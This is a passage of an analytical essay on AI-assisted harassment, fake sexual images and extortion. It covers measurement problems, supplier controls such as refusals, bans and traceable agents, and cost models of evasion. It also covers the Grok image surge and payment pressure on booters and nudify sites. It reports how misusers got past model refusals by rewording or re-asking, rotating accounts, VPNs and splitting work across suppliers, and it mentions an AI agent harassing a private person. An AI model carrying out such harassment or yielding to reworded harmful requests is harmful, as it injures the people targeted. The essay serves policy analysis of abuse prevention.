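Surveys like these could miss even a steep rise in harassment by agents. In one, 5% of people told Thomas and colleagues that they had experienced sustained harassment. If agents were responsible for one in a hundred of those cases, and that number rose ninefold, the total would go from 5% to 5.4%. With about 1,650 people in each survey, as in New Zealand, researchers could not reliably detect a rise of less than about 1.5 percentage points. Even two surveys of 10,000 people each could easily miss a 0.4-point rise. Surveys also count victims rather than messages, so the total doesn't change if someone receives 150 threats instead of 15.

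Official counts have different problems. A platform that removes twice as many fake reviews as the year before may have received twice as many, or may have bought a better detector. Reports of synthetic sexual images can rise because more people have learned where to report them, probably helped by publicity such as the January 2026 row over images made with the chatbot Grok. A restaurant owner who has paid an extortionist to remove bad reviews may prefer not to tell anyone, so complaints could stay flat while extortion grows.

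Researchers could separate these effects by running the same detector on old and new material, as Two Six did, and having people check a sample of the material it didn't flag. To test whether AI systems repeat false accusations, researchers could ask several systems the same questions about the same people every few months. Shambaugh asked only one round of questions, which isn't enough to test this.

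### How the predictions have held up

The evidence is much better on how attackers work than on how many there are.

| Prediction | Evidence so far | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents take over research and writing | The attack on Shambaugh | Supported, but mostly by one case |
| Attackers put more effort into each message | Shambaugh; more images and languages in fake posts on X | Some support, mainly from political campaigns |
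| Strangers attack private people who get in their way | Shambaugh | One example, no trend |
| Accounts hold attackers back | IntelEye's failed accounts; steady numbers of fake accounts on X | Indirect support |
| More people become attackers | Surveys that can't identify agents | Untested |
| Growth comes mostly from people who don't fear punishment | Campaigns by foreign governments; Rathbun's careless operator | Untested |

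Foreign governments' campaigns are weak evidence for the last prediction because such governments ran influence campaigns long before agents existed. To test the prediction, researchers would need to know how many attackers within reach of the police had also started using agents.

When Matias asked for examples on November 14, 2026, he wrote that he expected both deliberate and unintentional harassment by agents to become more common. His need to ask suggests that nobody was counting cases systematically, but it is not good evidence that attacks were rare. Victims often can't tell what kind of software is behind an account, and they may not want more attention.

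In a comment under Shambaugh's last post, a reader described deleting a social media page after a stalker sent 300 bots, programmed with the reader's personal information, to post insults. If true, this is a clear case of automated harassment, but nobody has verified the story, and the bots may have been simple scripts rather than agents.

Examples would be hard to count even if more volunteers collected them, because people also pretend to be agents. Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University study that estimated that 54% of the activity on Moltbook came from humans posing as bots.

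## What can the companies that supply AI models do?

An API provider handles every request its customers make, including requests for the research and writing that AI has made cheap. It can refuse requests, monitor each customer's requests over time, close accounts, check identities, cap spending, and give each agent an ID that can be traced to its owner. How much these measures raise an attacker's costs depends largely on whether he will switch to an open-weight model.

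### What each measure costs an attacker

The table gives rough estimates for the month-long campaign priced earlier, in which an agent using GPT-6 Luna sends one victim 150 messages and the attacker values his time at $25 an hour.

| Measure | Added cost | Assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | About $2 per refusal | Rewording the request takes five minutes |
| Account ban | $12.50 to $50 per ban | Getting back to work takes half an hour to two hours |
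| Phone check | $0.26 per account | Average price of a verification code for a US account |
| Spending limit of $5 a month | Nothing for research and writing alone; about $6 for the whole campaign | Four extra accounts at $1.50 each |
| Traceable agent | $320 for each extra one-in-1,000 chance of conviction | An 80-month sentence, valued at $320,000 |

Monitoring by itself costs the attacker nothing, but it determines how often he loses an account. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) gives a range for the time needed to recover from a ban, which Musser thought might be generous. Bans can be a minor expense for someone who expects them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that one person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts in turn to write fake political news. If every change of account followed a ban, and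 each ban cost $6.84, Musser's average for low-paid Russian propaganda workers, the 28 replacements added about $190, or six cents for each of the roughly 3,300 headlines, stories and image prompts.

Simple identity checks add even less. Anthropic blocks access to Claude from Iran, but Iranian state-aligned operators signed up anyway, using foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which hide a user's location. Asking for a passport would presumably stop more people, but it would also inconvenience every legitimate customer.

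A spending limit barely affects a harasser with one victim, because the text costs so little. It hinders an extortionist more. Profiling 13,000 people and writing to each of them once costs about $1,300, so with a limit of $5 per account he would need more than 260 accounts. Opening those would cost about $400 at three minutes each, or over $3,000 at half an hour each.

Criminals can also avoid all these checks by using someone else's account. Anthropic describes data thieves who stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for roughly three weeks. The identity on file was the company's, and the company was presumably billed for the thieves' usage.

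Traceability could deter attackers more than the other measures combined, because the risk of prison is already the biggest deterrent for an attacker within reach of the police. A supplier that can match an agent to a paying customer can give investigators a lead. However, the estimate in the table is only a calculation, since nobody has measured how much traceable agents would raise the chance of a conviction.

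### Why one request rarely gives a harasser away

A tenant writing a complaint might ask an AI agent to find out who owns the building, whether other tenants have sued the owner, and where to send a letter. Someone planning to smear the owner needs the same facts. The two differ in how they use the answers, and the supplier may never see that. Even requests that look odd can have an ordinary purpose. Anthropic found a Kenyan operator using one template to produce batches of 50 seemingly spontaneous posts, both for political propaganda and to advertise shops.

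Software still makes many mistakes in recognising sexualised images, though they should be easier to recognise than hostile research. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) examines pictures that the chatbot Grok made in public conversations on X. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations as ones in which a user asked for and received a sexualised image of a real person. A researcher checked them and found that 1,526 qualified, so 42% of the flags were wrong. The three people who labelled a test sample sometimes disagreed about whether a picture was intimate, or even whether it showed a real person.

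Many of the requests were for small changes, such as a shorter hem or a different pose, and three-quarters of the conversations involved at least two kinds of change. Some users supplied a photograph of a person and a picture of a costume and asked Grok to combine them. Fontana and colleagues conclude that safeguards have to evaluate the whole conversation, because each step can look harmless on its own.

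Harassers are also rare among a supplier's customers. Suppose one customer in 10,000 is a harasser, and software catches 90% of harassers while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged customers would be harassers, so a supplier that automatically banned everyone flagged would mostly punish innocent customers.

Suppliers can detect harassment more easily by looking at many requests together, since 150 messages about one private person in a month are a much clearer sign of it than any single message. Anthropic uses software that summarises large numbers of conversations and looks for patterns of misuse, as well as classifiers that check individual requests and replies. But no single supplier can see the pattern if the attacker divides the work among several, as MJ Rathbun's operator did.

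### Musser's cost model

In 2023 researchers still disagreed about whether language models would save propagandists any money. Musser compared the cost of a short post written by a person with the cost of one that a model drafts and a person checks. From job advertisements and press reports about Russian propaganda offices, Musser estimated wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour. At those rates, a post written by a person costs 44 cents on average.

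Using the model is cheaper when

(w / (αL) + m) / p < w / L.

Here w is the hourly wage, L is the number of posts a person writes in an hour, and m is the fee for one model-written draft. People can check drafts α times as fast as they write posts, and p is the share of drafts that are usable. Musser varied α from 2 to 10, based on studies of programmers working with AI, and m from $0.0006 to $0.024.

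On average, the model saved money once more than 25% of its drafts were usable, though the break-even point could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 51%. If 75% were usable, a propagandist would save about $3 million on 10 million posts, roughly two-thirds of the cost of writing them.

A supplier can reduce that saving by banning the propagandist. If each draft carries a chance λ of a ban, and each ban costs the propagandist P, monitoring adds P × λ to the expected cost of a draft. Ban rates below 0.1% per draft made little difference. If the only alternative was to write by hand, a rate of about 4% was needed to cancel the whole saving from a model that produced usable drafts 75% of the time.

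Monitoring can add much less to a propagandist's costs when an open-weight model is available, because he will switch to it once bans cost him more than using a worse model would. Musser considered a case where the open-weight model was 90% as reliable as the hosted one and more than half of each model's drafts were usable. Even ideal monitoring then added less than $250,000 per 10 million posts. Elsewhere the paper gives a maximum of $740,000 when 75% of the hosted model's drafts and 70% of the open-weight model's are usable, but its own formula gives about $96,000.

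The next table updates Musser's model with 2026 prices for GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It keeps Musser's wage figures but assumes that each draft uses 5,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, far more than the 40 tokens Musser allowed for. The last column assumes that nobody checks the posts, and that unusable posts are wasted but don't harm the campaign.

| | 2023 | 2026, a person checks each post | 2026, nobody checks |
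| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average fee per draft | 1.2 cents | 0.1 cents | 0.1 cents |
| Share of drafts that must be usable | 25% | About 20% | Under 1% |
| Cost per usable post, if 75% are usable | 13 cents | 12 cents | 0.13 cents |
| Most that monitoring can add per 10 million posts, if an open-weight model is 90% as reliable | $110,000 to $220,000 | $100,000 to $210,000 | $5,000 to $10,000 |

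Cheaper tokens hardly change the results if a person reads every draft, because that person's wages make up most of the cost. Without that person, the results change a great deal, and one ban for every 14,000 drafts would be enough to make the open-weight model cheaper, compared with about one for every 600 at 2023 prices.

The same reasoning applies to the person sending 150 messages. Luna saves him about $200 compared with working by hand, so if he won't use any other model, it would take 4 to 16 bans in a month to wipe out the saving. If he is willing to switch, a single ban is enough to move him to DeepSeek's model, because it would cost him only about $10 more than Luna. Even a $10 rise would also deter some people from a quick, low-risk attack, as the attack-threshold model showed.

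### What OpenAI and Anthropic have reported

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives the fullest description of harassment. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister soon afterwards. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the same user, whose account was still open, asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help. The refusal therefore delayed the campaign by two weeks at most.

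The campaign achieved little. According to the user, social media platforms removed almost 200 of its accounts within days. None of the YouTube videos OpenAI found had more than four views.

Other progress reports described attacks on individual Chinese dissidents. Operators spread a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone for Jie Lijian, who was alive. They claimed to have used over 50 fake accounts against a pro-Taiwan user of X, who received hostile comments and private messages containing terrorist images. OpenAI matched some of these claims to real posts, but its models did not seem to have written the posts. The operators used Chinese open-weight models on their own computers, and OpenAI learned of the wider operation largely because one operator asked an OpenAI model for help with paperwork.

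Refusals have also had partial success. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes another group that wanted short insults aimed at the dissident Li Ying; ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on him. Anthropic reports that Claude flagged one fabricated dossier on a Malaysian opposition politician as defamatory and balked, but the customer negotiated milder wording and carried on. In a Chinese surveillance case, Claude refused to write a report, but when the user asked again, it produced guidance naming ten private citizens for police "control". In a related case, it complied over many sessions. Anthropic concedes that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly".

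Neither company gives a typical time from first misuse to ban, though a rough minimum can be estimated in some cases. Anthropic banned a French advertising agency that ran about 70 fake news sites. The sites were posting near-identical articles on September 11, 2025, and Anthropic's report covers bans from December 2025 onwards. If Claude was already writing the articles in September, the agency kept its account for at least eleven weeks. Anthropic still describes this as an early disruption, because the sites had not yet attracted a real audience.

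Suppliers often get their first clue from outsiders. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) credits a lead from WhatsApp. Anthropic found the Kenyan operator after OpenAI warned it about someone who kept returning to ChatGPT. Sharing such warnings makes it harder for a banned customer to switch to another hosted model, which seems common. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the people it bans increasingly use several companies' models.

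The published totals don't show how much harassment the companies stop. OpenAI (2025) says it has disrupted and reported over 40 networks of all kinds since February 2024. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, but no comparable figure exists for harassment. Anthropic also says it chose its cases because they were notable, not typical. A man using a chatbot to torment his former wife would probably not appear in these reports even if the supplier had banned him.

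### The surge of sexualised images on Grok

Grok provides something close to a natural experiment, because its owner, xAI, made a form of abuse extremely easy and then restricted it within weeks. Making and sharing a sexualised image of a real person used to involve finding a tool, uploading a photograph, generating the picture and posting it. Grok combined these steps, as Fontana and colleagues point out. A user could reply to a woman's photograph on X with a one-line request, and Grok would post the result publicly.

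xAI released the editing feature in December 2025. On December 31 its owner, Elon Musk, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests soared. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, used data from an analytics company to count the images Grok posted. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, made a separate estimate from a random sample of 20,000 images.

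| Period | Access on X | What researchers found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nine days before Musk's posts | Free, once the feature was out | 311,762 images of all kinds |
| December 31 to January 8 | Free | Over 4.4 million images, of which at least 1.8 million (41%) were sexualised images of women |
| December 29 to January 8 | Free | About 3 million sexualised images of men, women and children, or 65% (CCDH) |
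| From January 8 or 9 | Paying subscribers only | Far fewer images, but no published count |
| From the following week | Also no real people in revealing clothing | Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis, but still produced leotards |
| February 19 to March 27 | After both restrictions | About 3% of image conversations produced a sexualised image of a real person on request |

The number of images rose 14-fold. Convenience and publicity together seem to have drawn in many people who had never bothered to make such images before. Price doesn't explain much of the increase, because the feature was already free when Musk drew attention to it. Tools that made this kind of abuse easier had also existed for years, but none had spread it on such a scale. Conger and colleagues note that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images, held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

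The fall is harder to measure. The January figures cover all images that look sexual, including those of people in swimwear. Fontana and colleagues counted only conversations in which a user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok produced one, so their 3% is not directly comparable with 41% or 65%. But even if a broader definition quadrupled their figure, it would be only 12%, so a large fall is likely.

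It is also unclear which restriction caused the fall. Conger and colleagues say the paid limit significantly reduced the number of images, which suggests that a small charge, or having to give payment details, put many users off. But governments were opening investigations at the same time, and some users may have got bored. The restrictions also didn't cover the separate Grok app, which still made pictures for people who had not subscribed, as Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports. Researchers who collected public posts couldn't see how many users moved to the app.

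Most of the remaining abuse came from a small group of users. Fontana and colleagues traced 1,526 cases to 839 users, and the 170 who appeared more than once made 56% of the requests. Banning just nine users would have removed 20% of the cases, provided they did not come back. The true concentration is probably higher, because the researchers saw only a sample of conversations and will have missed many repeat requests. In this case, monitoring each user's history would have been much more effective than judging each picture alone.

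### Would attackers switch to open-weight models?

Some clearly would. The groups behind the 2026 influence campaigns ran downloaded Chinese models, as did the Chinese police staff whose reports reached OpenAI. For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 24,105 fake sexual images and videos from a section of the forum 4chan between January 27 and March 8, 2026. About 42% of the images came from Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight models, and 66.5% of the videos came from Wan, which is also open-weight. The study began after xAI had restricted Grok and includes no earlier counts, so it can't show whether Grok's users had moved to 4chan.

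Cui and colleagues found that 56% of the people in these images were not celebrities, compared with 5% in earlier research. Part of that difference comes from the choice of forum, since Mr. Deepfakes allowed only images of celebrities and 4chan has no such rule. The finding still shows that supplier controls on hosted models leave many private people unprotected.

The usual reply is that most attackers are casual and will use whatever is easiest. Musser makes a similar point about propagandists, who rarely used fake video for years after the technology appeared and took up AI images only when the tools became simple. Some operators OpenAI banned in 2026 had used VPNs to reach ChatGPT even though capable Chinese models were available to them, and OpenAI could not say why.

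*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) found the same division among people who make fake sexual images. Skilled users gathered on 4chan to exchange open-weight models and advice, while posts on the Reddit forums in the study mostly directed people to commercial apps. The open-weight model that 4chan users mentioned most often came up 1,049 times there and 18 times on Reddit.

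Casual attackers can get help from skilled ones, however. On 4chan, one person posts a photograph and another makes the fake, so the person with the grudge doesn't need to install anything. The most prolific producer in Cui and colleagues' data made 780 items. In 56% of cases where a newcomer started making images, Medeiros and colleagues linked the change to members who taught others. A few experts can therefore undo some of the protection that inconvenience provides, much as botnet operators did by serving unskilled spammers.

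Inconvenience may also be a weaker protection against written abuse than against fake images. DeepSeek sells access to its open-weight model on its own servers, so an attacker can use it without a powerful computer or any technical skill. DeepSeek and other companies that host such models could also refuse requests and ban customers, but an attacker only needs to find one that doesn't. Supplier controls are therefore most useful against impulsive people, whom a refusal or a small charge may stop. They add a few dollars and a short delay for an organised group or a professional.

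### What the law requires of suppliers

Lawmakers have focused on sexual images and on the people and platforms that spread them. Medeiros and colleagues reviewed the Take It Down Act in the United States, the European Union's AI Act and Britain's Online Safety Act, and argue that all three fail to address the tools that make the images easy to produce. They think that even a law against creating the images does not deter people who distribute "nudify" software, share modified models or teach others to use them.

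Grok came under legal pressure partly because it is built into a social network. In early 2026 the European Commission opened a formal investigation of X because of the risk of manipulated sexual images. It did so under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. That law applies less clearly to a company that sells only a model, whose customers post the results elsewhere. Rules written for intimate images also don't cover an agent that researches a private person and drafts a false accusation.

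Early evidence on deterrence is discouraging. According to Fontana and colleagues, *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) found that a new American law did not reduce activity on three forums where people make fake sexual images. Many of the forum users whom Medeiros and colleagues studied knew about the laws and were not worried by them. The researchers found it more encouraging that Civitai, a large website for sharing image models, banned models made to imitate real people. They see the ban as evidence that companies hosting open-weight models can act effectively, even though nobody can recall copies that users have already downloaded.

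## Does cutting off payments work?

Sellers of attacks need a way to take payment, and a bank is much harder to replace than a web address. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) builds on a 2011 study in which several of the same researchers bought goods advertised in spam and traced the payments. Three banks served the sites behind more than 95% of the spam in that study. A seller could replace a web address in minutes for a few dollars, but one that lost its bank could spend weeks finding another and forfeit hundreds of thousands of dollars.

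### How a complaint reaches a seller

When a customer pays by card, the seller's bank asks the customer's bank to approve the payment through a network such as Visa or Mastercard. If the seller disappears and customers demand refunds, the seller's bank has to pay the refunds. Many banks therefore refuse risky businesses, and those that accept them may charge 10% or more of each sale, compared with under 2% for an ordinary shop.

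Banks also commonly keep 10% of a risky seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days, which is known as a holdback. At 180 days, the bank always holds about $600,000 from a business with sales of $1 million a month. The business can lose all of that money if someone reports it for a crime.

A test purchase reveals which bank and which account received the money. If the goods are counterfeit, the brand owner can send this evidence to the card network, which can fine the bank if it does nothing. The purchase costs a few tens of dollars, and the penalties are much larger. KrebsOnSecurity (2012) quotes the manager of a pharmacy programme, who wrote that in November 2011 Visa began imposing fines of $25,000 for every web address that sold brands such as Viagra.

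### What happened after complaints

Over about two years, McCoy and colleagues tried to place 676 orders with 40 programmes selling drugs or pirated software, and 429 succeeded. They also learned when brand owners had complained about particular accounts. In all but a handful of cases, the seller stopped using the account within 30 days of the complaint.

The next table shows what the researchers found when they went on buying from a seller that had stopped using an account.

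| What happened next | 185 accounts without a complaint | 48 accounts with a complaint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The seller used the same bank | 67 (36%) | 5 (10%) |
| The seller used another bank | 84 (45%) | 33 (69%) |
| No later purchase succeeded | 34 (18%) | 10 (21%) |

Complaints made sellers change banks, and sellers who switched often lost the money their old bank was holding back. It is unclear whether complaints stopped sellers from accepting cards, because the gap of three percentage points could easily be due to chance.

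The table understates the effect of complaints, however, because it includes only accounts that had already gone out of use. Without a complaint, an account could last a long time. One drug seller used the same account at a Latvian bank for over a year. The last row may also include sellers that recovered after the researchers stopped buying.

Complaints seem to have worked better against pirated software than against drugs. After a complaint, purchases stopped going through for 6 of 16 software accounts but only 4 of 32 drug accounts. One large software company had pursued every software programme and every new account the programmes opened. One programme, OEMPay, told its partners in late November 2011 that it was closing while it looked for a new way to take payments. A forum member declared that the trade was coming to an end, and a week later wrote that all the programmes had closed.

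A Latvian bank that served several software sellers failed at about the same time for unrelated reasons, so the company's campaign was not solely responsible for the sellers' payment problems. But the failure doesn't explain why they had so much trouble at other banks. McCoy and colleagues conclude that closing accounts occasionally raises sellers' costs, but that driving them out of business takes persistence.

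### How sellers responded

Every merchant account has a code for the type of goods sold. In 2010, close to 90% of the drug payments had the correct code. Visa then classed pharmacies as high-risk, and sellers began passing pills off as cosmetics or groceries. By the last two months of the study, about 70% of drug payments had the wrong code. One software seller took payments through the account of a car rental agency in Spain. Miscoding can be risky for sellers because it breaks the rules whatever the goods are, so a bank can close the account without waiting for a brand owner to complain.

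Other sellers exploited the rule that only a brand's owner could complain about sales of that brand. Two programmes selling pirated software dropped the complaining company's products, continued to sell other companies', and kept their banks. Some pharmacies replaced Viagra with an unbranded version.

Sellers also tried to spot test purchases. Fourteen drug programmes telephoned customers to check their orders, and some demanded identity documents. This drove away real customers too. After one programme began asking for photo identification, a partner who referred customers to it reported that only about 10% of orders were going through.

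Pressure on payments then created a market for a new kind of middleman, as spam filters had for botnet operators. McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* describes "rogue payment facilitators", which sell card processing designed to survive complaints. Sellers of counterfeit electronics and luxury goods came to depend on them as brand owners complained more often. When researchers at New York University used secret shoppers to find the accounts behind counterfeit sales, the sellers quickly took evasive action, according to APWG.

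NYU Tandon's *Spam Trail Leads to China’s Three Largest Banks* reports that three Chinese banks handled 97% of 300 purchases of fake goods. Because so few banks were involved, they could serve as a choke point, but only if they act on complaints.

### Booters, or harassment at 65 cents an attack

Booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, are the closest thing to a harassment business with good financial records. *Booted*, by Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, reports that vDOS earned over $597,000 in two years from 915,000 attacks. That is about 65 cents per attack, or $1.42 per hour of attack. Asylum Stresser, an older booter, made about seven cents per attack.

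Attackers may have valued success at more than 65 cents, despite the low average. vDOS sold subscriptions from $5 to $300, so someone who wanted a single attack had to pay at least $5. Further attacks within the subscription's limits cost nothing extra, which probably encouraged customers to launch more.

Karami, Park and McCoy (2016), in *Stress Testing the Booters*, examined data from the booters vDOS, Asylum and Lizard Stresser. Most targets were home internet connections and gaming servers. Many attacks were presumably attempts to win a game or annoy another player, which is a mild form of harassment, but the same service would work against a former partner.

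Booters were more vulnerable to payment pressure than pill sellers because they were smaller. Asylum, a booter, took about $35,000 in 18 months, 99.4% of it through PayPal. Setting up a dedicated card-processing account for a high-risk business cost roughly $25,000 to $50,000, which was affordable for a pharmacy programme earning millions but not for Asylum.

In 2014 the researchers worked with PayPal and the FBI to cut off payments to booters. Their software visited booters' checkout pages and recorded the PayPal account each one used, without completing a payment. After about six weeks of monitoring, they began reporting the accounts. PayPal froze the money in them while it investigated, and looked for more booters itself. The table covers the 23 booters that had been using PayPal fairly reliably.

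| | Six weeks before | Nearly seven weeks after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average life of a PayPal account | 7.8 days | 3.1 days |
| Share of the time that PayPal was unavailable | 20% | 63% |
| Share of booters able to take PayPal on a given day | 70% to 80% | About half within two days, later 10% to 30% |

Seven of the 23 booters shut down, and most of the others turned to alternatives such as Bitcoin. Booters also began hiding their web addresses from PayPal or asking customers to request payment details individually. The fall in PayPal payments was too sudden to be a coincidence, but some of the booters that shut down might have closed anyway, and the study had no comparison group of booters that PayPal left alone. Karami and colleagues warn that they did not watch for long enough to know whether the effect would last.

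### Did the customers go elsewhere?

Some customers probably won't switch to Bitcoin if a service loses PayPal. Lizard Stresser accepted only Bitcoin, and fewer than 2% of its registered users bought a subscription, compared with 15% at Asylum and 23% at vDOS. Of 225 messages to its support team, 42 were from people who wanted to pay with PayPal. Part of the gap may be due to publicity. The group behind Lizard Stresser had just made headlines by attacking Sony's and Microsoft's gaming networks, so many people probably registered out of curiosity.

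vDOS provides better evidence because its leaked records cover the period before and after it lost PayPal accounts in 2015. KrebsOnSecurity (2017) reports figures from a study of those records by researchers at New York University. In August 2015, PayPal income was $12,458 below its average for the previous five months, and Bitcoin income rose by $6,360, about half of the loss. vDOS then tried other companies that could process cards, but income from those fell from $18,167 in September to $1,700 the following June. Monthly revenue from all sources dropped from a peak of over $42,000 to just over $20,000.

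Most customers who had relied on PayPal never came back. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy also found in *Undermining Cybercrime* that people who had used regulated payment methods were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin.

The number of attacks fell by 40%, from just under 100,000 a month to just under 60,000. This is the most useful result for potential victims, although the attack records are incomplete. A reader of KrebsOnSecurity objected that PayPal had been seizing much of vDOS's income for years, so its owners may have been better off with $20,000 in Bitcoin than with $40,000 mostly through PayPal. If so, the study overstates the damage to their profits, but the objection doesn't apply to the fall in attacks.

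Nobody tracked where the lost customers went. Some may have joined other booters, but PayPal was acting against many of those too, so customers who insisted on PayPal had fewer options. Police have since applied other pressure, including seizing booters' web addresses, which Vu, Kristoff and colleagues study.

The response to losing PayPal fits the attack-threshold model, in which small obstacles deter many attackers once an attack is cheap. If a customer takes half an hour to work out how to pay in Bitcoin, that adds $12.50 in time to the cost of the attack. In the model's baseline example, an increase of that size would deter about 36% of people who attack using an agent. But the obstacle works only once per customer, because someone who has learned to use Bitcoin can do it again in minutes.

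### "Nudify" services

A "nudify" service turns an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. It earns money much as a booter does, by selling subscriptions or credits to people who mostly lack the skill to do the job themselves. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found 181 websites that made fake sexual images or videos from uploaded photographs. Together the sites had over 40 million unique visitors a month, and some charged as little as $1 per picture.

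The sums are much larger than in the booter market, but the estimates are rough.

| What was estimated | Amount | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly revenue of nudify websites (Thred) | About $36 million | Extrapolated from visitor numbers |
| Revenue of apps that can nudify (Mobile Marketing Reads' *Investigation finds dozens of AI “nudify” apps operating across the App Store*) | About $117 million | Includes money from users who made no fake nudes |
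| Commissions one service says it has generated for promoters (Patane, in *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*) | $2.6 million | The service's own figure, which Patane could not verify |

According to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, the service behind the $2.6 million claim pays promoters up to 40% of the revenue they bring in. If that claim is true, those promoters generated at least $6.5 million in sales. Patane also found a network of about 45,000 probably automated accounts on X, which advertised one prominent service more than 74,000 times in eleven months. Those accounts would have little purpose if the service could not take payments. Harassment in this case therefore has the "dependency chain" that Thomas and colleagues say it generally lacks.

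The researchers found references to Square on 39 of the 181 sites, Stripe on at least 25 and PayPal on 20. A logo doesn't prove that the company handles a site's payments, though, and the researchers saw no evidence that the companies knew about these uses. On the 28 sites they examined more closely, card payments went through cryptocurrency middlemen. The customer sees an ordinary card form but the site receives cryptocurrency, so the card company may have trouble telling what the customer bought.

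This is a serious reason to doubt that the booter results would hold today. Losing PayPal hurt vDOS because its customers didn't want to use Bitcoin. A nudify site that uses one of these middlemen can receive cryptocurrency from customers who have never owned any. Card companies could still refuse to serve the middlemen, who may also have many lawful customers.

Other ways of collecting payment are more cumbersome. One site with over a million visitors a month recruited "dealers" to collect money through their personal accounts on services such as Venmo and Cash App, and advertised earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month. The site presumably gives up part of its revenue to pay them, and each dealer is one more person police could identify.

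At least four of the 28 sites took Telegram Stars, a currency people can buy through Apple's and Google's app stores and spend on the messaging service Telegram. Most of the nudify bots on Telegram took them too. Apple and Google might not be able to see what a customer spends Stars on, but Telegram runs the currency, so it should find it easier to cut off a particular seller.

Apple and Google have more direct control over apps sold in their own stores. They take up to 30% of the price, which would be as much as $35 million on revenue of $117 million. Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* reports that Apple removed 15 apps and Google seven after the group and Bloomberg News drew attention to them. In March 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue could still easily find nudify apps in both stores, but by June the same searches no longer turned them up. Removal from a store cuts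 off payments and the supply of new users, so it should hurt an app more than losing a card processor. Nobody has measured how many users moved to websites.

No one has published a before-and-after study of nudify sites like the one of vDOS. In August 2025, 47 attorneys general of American states and territories wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google and Apple about fake sexual images, asking the companies to look for sellers themselves instead of waiting for reports (State Attorneys General, 2025). The 2026 survey found that a large market remained, but no earlier survey used the same methods, so it can't show whether the letter had any effect.

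### Who would complain?

A brand owner has a trademark to defend and a budget for test purchases, but a woman who finds a fake nude of herself online often can't tell which service made it and has no formal standing with a card network. Someone would have to make test purchases on behalf of victims in general, as the university researchers did with booters.

The purchases would be cheap. A bundle of credits on a typical nudify site starts at $9.99, so buying one from each of the 181 sites would cost about $1,800 a month, or $22,000 a year, plus staff time. The buyers would not need to upload anyone's photograph, since the payment alone may reveal the account that receives the money. Middlemen that convert card payments to cryptocurrency would make some purchases harder to trace. The sellers would keep the money unless the bank recovered it.

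### Smears and fake accounts

Payment pressure probably works less well against sellers of smears. In a comment under the 2012 KrebsOnSecurity article, Stefan Savage, who co-wrote *Priceless*, said that sales fall by about 90% when a seller loses Visa and has to rely on unfamiliar payment methods. But he made an exception for buyers who are frightened or very determined. Recorded Future paid $4,200 for a smear campaign, and someone willing to spend that much to ruin a business is probably determined enough to learn to use cryptocurrency.

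Extortion fits Savage's other exception, because the person paying is the victim. Savage's example was ransomware, whose victims will buy an unfamiliar payment card at a supermarket if that is what the criminal demands. A person desperate to have an accusation removed may do the same. The removal firms that Bhalerao and McCoy contacted would take bank transfers, which suggests they did not expect their banks to object. If the firms include bank details in their quotes, investigators posing as victims could identify those accounts without paying.

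Sellers of fake accounts look more like booters. They serve many customers who spend little, and the Cambridge researchers identified only 17 sellers of phone verification. Twenty American verifications cost about $5, which is less than the value of the half hour a buyer might have to spend learning to pay in cryptocurrency. But much less is known about how these sellers get paid, and cutting off other payment methods would not affect regular buyers who already have cryptocurrency.

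### Attackers who buy nothing from a criminal

The man in the KIRO 7 case needed only a phone, so no bank or card company could have stopped him by cutting off payments to a seller.

An attacker with an agent may not need a criminal seller either. In the month-long campaign run with GPT-6 Luna, he pays OpenAI for the model like any other customer, and the only item he is likely to buy from a dubious seller is phone verification. He doesn't need that if he uses his own phone number or an account he already has. He also doesn't pay a model supplier if he runs an open-weight model on his own computer.

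Cutting off payments also doesn't directly block free services. Nudify sites typically give new users one to five free images, which may be enough for someone to humiliate a former partner. Because paying customers fund those images, a site that loses its income may have to stop offering them. But the volunteers on 4chan who make fakes for admiration don't depend on that income.

### Do card companies become censors?

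Savage told KrebsOnSecurity that complaints to card networks don't require a judge or a police officer. That makes them fast, but it also means a lawful business can lose its income without a hearing.

In July 2025 the online games shop Steam removed some adult games, and the smaller shop itch.io hid all adult games from its search results. The campaign group Collective Shout had asked payment companies to stop serving shops that sold games depicting rape and incest. Many of the affected games were legal and involved neither subject. Mastercard denied judging any game or demanding restrictions. Valve, which owns Steam, replied that the pressure had come through intermediaries, which cited Mastercard's rule against sales that could harm its brand. With these conflicting accounts, an affected developer would have struggled to find out who had made the decision.

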